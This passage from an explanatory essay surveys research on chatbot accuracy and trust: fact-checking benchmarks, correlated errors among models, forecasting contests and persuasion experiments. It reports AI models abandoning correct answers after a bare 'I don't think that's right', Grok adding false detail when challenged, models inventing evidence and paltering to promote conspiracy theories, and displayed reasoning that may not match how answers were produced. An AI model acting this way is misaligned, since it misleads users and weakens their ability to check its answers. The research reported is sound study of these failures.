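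GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while DeepSeek 7B, a much smaller model, did so in about 40%. Size and capability don't explain the overall pattern, though, because leading models also differed widely from one another. All 14 models tested are now older, so the percentages may not describe current ones.

When users had asked for advice, the models often referred them to someone else, usually a professional. They did this in 57.3% of replies about health advice and 49.4% about legal advice, but in only 14.3% about political advice, perhaps because there is no obvious professional to recommend. Alnasser and colleagues don't say whether these referrals were appropriate. Sending someone with frequent migraines to a doctor may be right, or it may let the model avoid defending a sound answer.

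Readers need something other than their own opinion to judge with, so a model doesn't respect their judgement simply by giving way. In the earlier example, a model got 90 of 100 questions right and a reader got 70. If the reader objected every time they disagreed, and the model always gave way, the reader would still have only 70 right answers. They would also believe that a better source had confirmed all 100, including the 30 they got wrong.

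A model that won't change its answer is no better. The user who compared the two videos had given Grok an excellent reason to change its answer about Minab, but Grok kept it. Respecting someone's judgement means responding to their reasons. When a reader only says "that's wrong", the model should keep a well-supported answer, ask what seems wrong with it and explain what evidence would change it. When the reader supplies that evidence, the model should change the answer and say so. The scripted objections couldn't test whether models do this, and it is the more important ability if every claim is to stay open.

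### Acting before the question is closed

The main objection to giving no one the final say is that decisions can't wait. A clinic has to order its flu vaccine before the season starts, and an editor has to run a video or hold it. If every claim stays open forever, it may seem that nobody could justify acting on one.

Closure for action settles what people will do now, while closure of inquiry rules out further challenges to the claim behind the decision. The clinic needs only closure for action. Mill went further and argued that people are justified in acting on an opinion because others are completely free to contradict it. Justice Jackson similarly distinguished ending a case from settling the question behind it.

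*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* takes a related idea, deliberative acceptance, from the political theorist Alfred Moore. Experts who disagree with a conclusion may go along with it for practical purposes, without changing their minds, if they think their objections got a fair hearing. They can raise the objections again later. A pharmacist at the clinic who would prefer a vaccine without thimerosal could accept the order on those terms. So a model shouldn't assume that everyone who signed a joint statement finds the evidence conclusive.

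Somebody therefore still has the final say over what the clinic does. What nobody gets is the power to declare the safety question finished.

The two kinds of closure are harder to separate in an emergency. The philosopher Ben Saunders argues that a government may temporarily censor vaccine misinformation during a pandemic, and that Mill's own reasoning supports this, because the conditions under which debate tends to expose errors are missing. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* replies that even a sincere government may struggle to tell when this exception applies. Governments also spread false and confusing messages during emergencies, and a ban can draw attention to what it forbids. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that censorship would always do more harm than the misinformation. A government can often act without censorship, for example by closing a school while letting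 people argue that it should have stayed open.

People can also keep a question open to delay a decision. A company that sells a harmful product benefits if every decision has to wait for one more study. But people can make a decision while the question is still open, and they don't have to hear the same objection twice. The clinic can place its order now and refuse to reconsider until someone brings new evidence. A chatbot that helped with the decision could make this easier by giving its answer, the date of the latest study it used, and the kind of result that would be a reason to stop using the vaccine.

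## How accurate models are compared with experts and crowds

A clinic that uses a chatbot to help choose its vaccines needs to know roughly how often the chatbot is right. Researchers usually estimate this by asking a model many questions and comparing its replies with an answer key. This works well for settled facts, such as the boiling point of iron. For a contested claim, someone first has to judge which answer is right, so the key is an opinion, though often a well-informed one.

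### Who writes the answer key

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated over an 18-year period. Each model had to predict which of six labels PolitiFact chose, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Answering "False" when PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" counts as an error, although it would not mislead anyone. The test measures how well a model's labels match PolitiFact's, which is a good guide to accuracy only where PolitiFact is right and the line between two labels is clear.

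The choice of questions also affects the results. Issues & Insights (2026), an American opinion site, describes a 100-question test by the research group Just Facts, which counted how often models gave left-wing and right-wing falsehoods. One question was what share of US households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. The test's answer was less than 1%, based on a government figure of 0.19%, and every model gave that answer.

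That answer is defensible for that exact question, but someone wondering how common child hunger is may have in mind families who struggle to afford food at some point in the year, and there are far more of those. All the models except Grok gave more falsehoods from the left than from the right, though this result depends heavily on which hundred beliefs the testers chose and how they worded them.

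### Grok, Perplexity and the fact-checkers

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected the English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. In the latest version of the paper, they count 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Most were about politics, economics or current events.

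People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier research found the same pattern among professional fact-checkers and crowds. Those accounts may post more falsehoods, or the bots, fact-checkers and crowds may share a bias against them. Elon Musk's company is unlikely to have deliberately biased Grok against Republicans, but Grok could have acquired such a bias from the articles in its training data.

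When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated it true and the other false. In the remaining third, at least one presumably gave a verdict in between.

Renault and colleagues compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, not far below the 64.0% rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

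Disagreement among fact-checkers limits how high a model can score when it is compared with them. If two fact-checkers rate 100 posts and agree on 64, a model can match both on those 64 but at most one of them on each of the other 36. Its average agreement with the two can't exceed 82%, even if it is right every time. A high score doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two fact-checkers can agree on a mistake.

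A fairer target is therefore 64%, the rate at which one fact-checker agrees with another. Both bots fell significantly short of it. The researchers also tested versions of Grok through its API, the interface for programmers. These versions agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and their rates didn't differ significantly from 64%, though a test with only 100 posts could easily miss a gap of several points. Still, the company had better versions available, so part of the public bot's shortfall seems to have come from the product.

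Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a bot's fact-check shifted the accuracy of people's beliefs roughly as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When the researchers disclosed which model had written the fact-check, reactions split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity.

### Breaking news

Professional fact-checks take time, so a chatbot is most useful before they come out. From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok just before publishing their article, then again afterwards. In the first five months they found 39 major errors.

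Many of the errors involved pictures or video. Most of the models said an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight was real. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences. One Gemini model called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated.

Publishing a fact-check often improved the models' answers, but not always. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture then gave correct information. Two Gemini models still gave incorrect information about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission. Grok had attributed an invented remark about Britain to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact's article appeared, Grok corrected that error but then made another, claiming that Mamdani wasn't the mayor.

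Readers can't work out how often the models fail from a count of 39 alone. The claims Full Fact investigates are also probably harder than the average question, because they are already fooling people.

OpenAI also said that Full Fact had used the API, which differs from ordinary ChatGPT, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. One of the errors supports the second objection. ChatGPT identified a fake picture of a political rally in Wigan as a car boot sale, and a Gemini model identified it as "the back of a bus". Both answers sound like guesses made without the picture. But a reader who pastes in a link may get the same kind of guess, possibly without being told that the picture didn't load.

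Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it. By then Gemini could find Full Fact's articles online, so the retest can't show what Gemini would have said when Full Fact first tested it.

Chatbots that search the web depend on the experts they compete with. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* counts how often Grok mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking site, during the Iran war. Mentions rose from 3 on 27 February to 147 the next day, when a school in Minab was hit, and had reached 560 by 8 April. Factnameh had traced key footage to the school within hours, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings. When Grok correctly located the footage, it may have been repeating the findings of people who had compared the building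 with maps and photographs. If fact-checkers stopped doing that work, models would probably get worse at locating footage.

### The same question every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, reports the first results of a broader benchmark. Every day for ten weeks, researchers asked chatbots the same 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions.

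The chatbots did much better here than in the trial. They answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main misinformation on the sensitive topics. Their most common faults were giving old figures as current and describing a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and gives examples of their answers. In mid-September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the weekly allowance for asylum seekers, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Several models gave 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, as the year England last won a major football trophy, but gave 2022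 on other days.

Gemini's answer about migrants shows how a model can go wrong with correct data. When it was asked how many people had crossed the Channel in small boats in the first half of 2026, it took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 who arrived in July to get 12,210. The subtraction is right, but the result still includes the people who arrived on 1 August. A reader who followed the link would have found both source figures and might well have missed the error.

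### False stories from governments

Chatbots also did fairly well against foreign propaganda. In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard tested them on 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had promoted since December 2025. The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot that received it pointed out the false premise.

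NPR then compared the chatbots with search engines. It counted a chatbot as failing if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a search engine as failing if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often, even though this standard favored search engines by passing any first page with at least one accurate link, whichever link the reader clicked.

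The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

Thirty questions are too few to rank individual products with much confidence, and all of them were in English. NPR cites a study in *Nature* that found models answered more favourably about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese. Someone who reads only Chinese might therefore get a less accurate picture from the same chatbot.

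### Why the results differ

Two other tests of news questions report similar error rates, though the rates measure different things. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of answers contained at least one factual error.

| Test | Material | What counted against a model | How often |
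|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | 100 posts on X | Disagreeing with a fact-checker | Grok 45.5%, Perplexity 42.3% |
| NewsGuard | 10 false claims in the news | Repeating the claim | More than 28% |
| NPR | 30 questions based on state propaganda | Not debunking the story | About 25% |
| Forum AI | More than 3,100 news questions | Any factual error in the answer | About 30% |

Forum AI's standard is strict because long answers give a model many chances to make a mistake. If an answer contains 20 checkable statements and the model has a 98% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, about 33% of its answers will contain at least one mistake. Some of these mistakes may not matter to the reader, such as a wrong date in the fourth paragraph when the question was who won the election.

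Combining several standards raises the failure rate further. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about elections failed Forum AI's test on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, although only about 36% contained a factual error. Most failures were therefore over bias or sources, which take more judgement to mark.

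Models find images harder to check than text. Wack and Warren sorted requests to Grok by whether the dispute was about a fact, the authenticity of a picture, video or recording, or whether someone had said the quoted words. A model can often check facts and quotations by finding a good article. There may be no article yet about a new fake image, so the model has to judge the image itself. Obvious flaws such as extra fingers are becoming rarer, and Full Fact's *What's the harm?* found that the strongest evidence of an image's origin was an invisible watermark, which appeared in 36 of 112 cases. A chatbot can't use that evidence unless it can read the watermark.

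Accuracy also depends on how recent a claim is and which sources the model can use. NewsGuard had already gathered evidence against the stories in NPR's test, whereas Full Fact asked its first round of questions before its own articles existed. The Stanford study found that giving models curated evidence improved their fact-checking. The same model can also do well in a chatbot that has time to search and badly in a summary box that must appear instantly. Gemini therefore has no single accuracy rate, and it is more useful to ask how accurate it is at a specific task, such as identifying this morning's photographs or explaining last year's vaccine studies.

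### Knowing facts and weighing evidence

A model can also know a subject well but weigh the evidence poorly. *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how University College London and UNESCO tested 33 models on climate change. Leading models usually scored about 90% on textbook questions and on understanding passages from scientific papers.

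Larger AI models scored only about 78% when asked how confident climate scientists are in conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The smallest models scored 47%. This is a problem for the view that models should just report what experts think, since that is one of the things they are worse at. When asked whether scientific evidence supported or contradicted a claim, even the best models were right only about 70% of the time.

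The researchers also had users argue with 15 of the models about common climate myths. After several rounds, accuracy had fallen by 30–35%. In most cases the model changed its answer after the first objection, which was simply "I don't think that's right". A benchmark that records only a model's first answer can therefore make the model look more accurate than it would be in a conversation.

### Forecasts

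Forecasting avoids much of the trouble with answer keys because, as with Goldman's eclipse, predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. One forecast is little evidence of skill, but over hundreds of questions, the events that a good forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time.

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to both people and AI systems. An AI forecaster from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading the summer contest, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time an AI had won the contest, according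 to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

The winner of a large contest is usually lucky as well as good, so comparing teams is more informative. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 in the spring and 20.03 a year earlier. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 about 93.5% of the time. The summer contest was therefore effectively a tie, although either team may be modestly better.

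Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places. The bots' near tie with the professionals depended on choosing good bots. A team of all 274 bots, including the weaker ones, lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question.

On ForecastBench, another forecasting test, AI has probably matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *The copier line* (2026) instead compares forecasters with the prediction-market prices that ForecastBench shows them for some questions. These prices reflect the views of a crowd of traders betting on the outcome. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and none demonstrably beat it.

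These results are still good evidence that models can weigh uncertain information, but much weaker evidence that they can judge cause and effect, which many contested claims are about. A town considering whether to end fluoridation wants to know what will happen to children's IQ and teeth if it does and if it doesn't. Only one of those futures will happen, so nobody can fully score a forecast of both.

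Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens. Specialists there thought models had improved but were still behind the top superforecasters. Models showed a similar weakness in the climate test. They were right 72–89% of the time about whether a single policy would increase or reduce warming, but did no better than chance on combinations of two.

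### Proofs and research proposals

In mathematics, software can sometimes settle whether a proof is correct. A proof checker accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from earlier ones. Anyone can run the checker and get the same result, so it doesn't matter whether a professor or a model wrote the proof. With such checks, mathematics comes about as close as any field to satisfying Rauch's rule against personal authority.

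On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each.

Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that counts only the mistakes found within a day. The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checkable proofs, says about 45% of the papers came with them. For those papers, a reader mainly needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, while mathematicians have to read the arguments in the rest.

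A model that can solve hard problems doesn't necessarily have good judgement about which problems are worth working on. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would have about a 4% chance of scoring 60% or higher, so even the best model may have had little skill. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored below it.

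The experts could be wrong about some of the proposals, and nobody will know until someone does the research. But other people matched their choices 77% of the time, which wouldn't happen if the choices were arbitrary. The contrast with mathematics probably exists because developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems that software can mark, and have nothing comparable for judgement.

Most contested claims are harder to check than a proof but easier to check than the merit of a research proposal. Where the Minab video was filmed is fairly easy to check, because anyone can compare the building in the clip with photographs of the school. It is harder to check how much weight the thimerosal research that Grok mentioned deserves. A model's good record on the first sort of question is weak evidence that it will do well on the second.

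### Whether several models count as several witnesses

Someone who doubts one chatbot can ask another, but their agreement means much less if the chatbots tend to make the same mistakes. The same is true of voters in Condorcet's jury theorem.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how often models make the same mistake. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so picking among them at random would produce a match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong,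 although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

Newer research suggests that the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote often missed it.

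An invented example shows how much a second opinion helps. Two models each answer 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and they chose wrong answers at random, any answer they agreed on would be right 99.6% of the time. Suppose instead that both are wrong on six questions and choose the same wrong answer on five of those. They then agree on 91 answers, of which 86 (94.5%) are right. Their agreement raises the reader's confidence from 90% to 94.5%, but the second model repeats half of the first model's ten errors.

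Published figures on shared errors depend on which questions researchers include. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong, which would give 5 out of 6, or 83%, in the example. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts every question that at least one model got wrong, which would give 5 out of 14, or 36%. The chance that an answer is wrong when two models agree on it is a different measure, and in the example it is only 5.5%.

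Asking the same model again may not help either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and several Claude models on hard science questions. When the researchers repeated a question, the models sometimes all kept giving the same wrong answer. The comparison covered only 46 questions, and at least one of its results wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence about how common such errors are. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher whom NPR interviewed, usually gets a better answer by telling a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. Unlike repeating the question, this may lead the model to pages it hadn't read.

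Shared errors also affect benchmarks that use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. Forum AI adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with a consensus of human experts 86% of the time. That helps, but the judges can still miss errors they share with the chatbots.

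Disagreement between models is often more useful to a reader than agreement. The two models in the example disagree on nine questions, and each is right on only four of them. A reader who compared their answers would know which nine to check first. If someone had asked two chatbots about the Minab clip and got Peshawar from one and Minab from the other, they would have had good reason to look for the building on a map.

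## Whom people trust, and whether they can tell a sound explanation from a misleading one

Someone who gets Peshawar from one chatbot and Minab from another knows there is something to check, but someone with only one answer must judge it by how much they trust the source and how good the explanation seems. Those are useful guides only if people trust accurate sources more than inaccurate ones and find sound explanations more convincing than misleading ones. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that both tendencies are weak.

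### Stated trust, use and influence

Researchers know much less about public views of AI fact-checking than about trust in human fact-checkers, according to *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), a news feature in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. It describes a study by Cameron Martel and colleagues in which both Democrats and Republicans preferred expert fact-checkers to laypeople. But participants could trust a lay jury as much as experts, or more, if it was large, had equal numbers from both parties and its members had consulted each other. Community Notes has many raters and rewards agreement across political lines, but its raters generally vote without discussing the note first.

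Fact-checkers can influence even people who say they don't trust them. In another study led by Martel, more than 14,000 Americans saw true and false headlines. Warning labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in the false headlines by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Among people who said they had little trust in fact-checkers, the labels still reduced sharing by more than 16%.

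Glauser reports that submissions to Community Notes fell substantially around the time Grok launched on X as an account that people could question. The drop doesn't mean users trusted Grok more than each other, because Grok usually answers within a minute and people often use a quick source that they don't fully trust.

Telling people that AI wrote a message also seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as drug imports. Some were told that an expert AI system had written the argument, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing. More than 90% of those who saw a label believed it, but support for the policies rose by nearly 10 percentage points whatever the label said.

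AI may have an advantage in presenting a view to people who disagree with it. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view, and more willing to look for further information about it, when they thought it came from AI rather than a person. This is compatible with the labelling study, because people can be open to a view without agreeing with it.

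### Fact-checkers with a political slant

If people could choose a chatbot that shared their politics, they might ignore corrections from any other. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* with 705 Americans and two chatbots built on GPT-5.1. One chatbot searched only left-leaning news outlets and the other only right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to reflect the outlook of its sources. Both also had to cite fact-checking sites where possible.

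Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and then rated their trust again. In the first experiment, everyone used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot. In the second, they chose one after seeing examples of the outlets each would search. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. This resembles the partisan split between users of Grok and Perplexity.

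Yet the chatbots changed people's minds whether or not their politics matched. The main exception was that participants' trust in true headlines that were awkward for their own side rose less when they saw the chatbot as politically distant.

Participants also followed the chatbots when they were wrong:

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
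|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A verdict of "false" lowered trust in a headline slightly more when it was mistaken than when it was correct, partly because people trusted the true headlines more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall. Participants were more careful with verdicts of "true". A mistaken one raised trust less than half as much as a correct one, perhaps because some of the false headlines looked implausible.

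Following these chatbots still helped on average, because they gave the correct verdict 80–91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline. If the shifts in the first experiment stayed the same with a less accurate chatbot, it would start to do more harm than good at an error rate of about 50% on true headlines and about 63% on false ones, ignoring cases where it gives no verdict. So the benefit came mostly from the chatbots' accuracy, and much less from participants' ability to spot errors.

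### The same model on both sides

Having one model argue for both truth and falsehood makes it easier to see whether people favour sound explanations. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued either for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. In the first three experiments, automated fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false.

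| Model | Change in belief after arguing for | Change in belief after arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The prompts allowed the models to invent evidence in every row except the third. In the first two experiments, arguing for the theories worked about as well as arguing against them. The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2. When researchers told it to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

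Participants rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and more informative than those of the model that argued against the theory, and rated the two models about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation. In the first experiment, it rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the misleading conversation and by 0.37 after the other. That gap is small, and in the second experiment it wasn't quite statistically significant. A sentence in the paper about all four experiments combined reports a small gap in the opposite direction, which may be a wording error. It is therefore safer to conclude that trust didn't fall after the misleading conversations than that it reliably rose more.

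The experiments measured trust by how far people agreed with the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT". Someone who trusts ChatGPT for recipes but not about vaccines has no good way to answer that. Even so, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Frequent users may have seen AI make more mistakes, though the experiments can't show whether that is the reason.

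Some results suggest that truth has an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory anyway, the share fell by 20.8 points. People seem to be more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believe.

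### Corrections and instructions to be accurate

After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably given them false claims, and had GPT-4o rebut those claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start.

This result suggests that corrections work, but it could also mean that people believe whichever model they heard from last. The fourth experiment offers some evidence against that explanation, because people who had heard the case against a theory mostly stayed sceptical after they also got a correction of any false claims. Corrections are less likely to work this well outside an experiment, where nobody tells people minutes later that the previous answer was misleading. In the Minab thread, Grok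 gave users more false detail when they objected.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments was more useful because it prevented much of the damage. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the effect of those arguments on belief fell by almost two-thirds. Its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. Part of the improvement came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model failed to promote the theory, often because it ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64% of the effect of standard GPT-4o.

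An argument can mislead without making any false statements. A chatbot could truthfully say that thimerosal contains mercury, that some mercury compounds damage the brain, and that manufacturers removed thimerosal from most American childhood vaccines. If it left out the large studies that found no harm, a reader could check all three statements and still wrongly conclude that thimerosal in vaccines was harmful. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. In the second experiment, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by an average of 11.5 points.

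These experiments tested models that were told to persuade people and, in most cases, allowed to lie, so the results don't show how often an ordinary chatbot misleads people. The experiments also excluded anyone who already firmly believed or rejected a theory, and those people may be harder to persuade.

### Many claims, few checks

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is useful, but readers can apply it only if they can tell which reasons are true.

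*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that people can tell a sound explanation from a misleading one during a conversation. The researchers compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders, who had cash incentives to do well. In the three experiments on opinions, people chatted by text about one of ten British policy proposals, without being told whether their partner was human. Compared with an unrelated chat, the models raised agreement by about 13 percentage points, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9.

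The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. Their score rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The AI normally wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters.

The limits also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. So making more claims seems to help persuade people, whether or not the claims are true. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* cites a study in *Science* which found that the harder chatbots try to persuade people,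 the less accurate their claims become.

After each conversation, people rated how much their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were almost unrelated to the actual share of inaccurate claims (the correlation was 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

The test was hard for participants because the chat ended if either side was inactive for four minutes, which left little time to look anything up. Software judged which claims were accurate, and its mistakes would make people look worse at detecting falsehoods than they are. But those mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a correlation that close to zero.

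The changes of opinion are not evidence of bad judgement. Whether Britain should adopt a policy depends partly on values, so there was no correct answer to check opinions against, and some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. The same is true of the final experiment, in which people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised donations by about 21p compared with an unrelated chat, while canvassers with charity fundraising experience raised them by about 7p. This shows that the AI could influence what people did with a small sum, but the experiment did not test whether they can recognise a false claim.

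When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had also shrunk, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

The studies so far put people into conversations designed to change their minds, but in ordinary life people can avoid such conversations or ask about something else. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

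This is reassuring about hidden influence on subjects that people rarely raise, but less so about contested claims, because someone who asks "is this true?" has already chosen the topic and wants an answer. They usually get a short reply rather than a long argument, though, so the effect probably falls between the two results. The study measured opinions about a policy, so it doesn't show whether people would have noticed if the hidden arguments were false.

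Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power models show in studies has not carried over to the real world. One likely reason is that persuaders struggle to get people's attention. A political firm told CBS News that it had sent more than 3 million AI-powered text messages to American voters in the 2026 campaign, which led to about 35,000 conversations, or one for every 86 messages. A chatbot that people choose to consult already has their attention.

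### Do reasoning, sources and confidence help?

Chatbots can show their reasoning, links to sources and confidence levels. These features help people defer selectively if they make people more likely to accept correct answers than wrong ones. Making people more likely to accept every answer only increases deference.

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that the reasoning a model displays mostly misleads people. The steps it shows may not be the ones that produced its answer, and users often see only a summary. But phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the model sound like a careful person, which can make it seem worth deferring to. They cite research in which having an explanation increased people's trust even when its content was random. They want AI companies and teachers to discourage people from asking models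 for their reasons.

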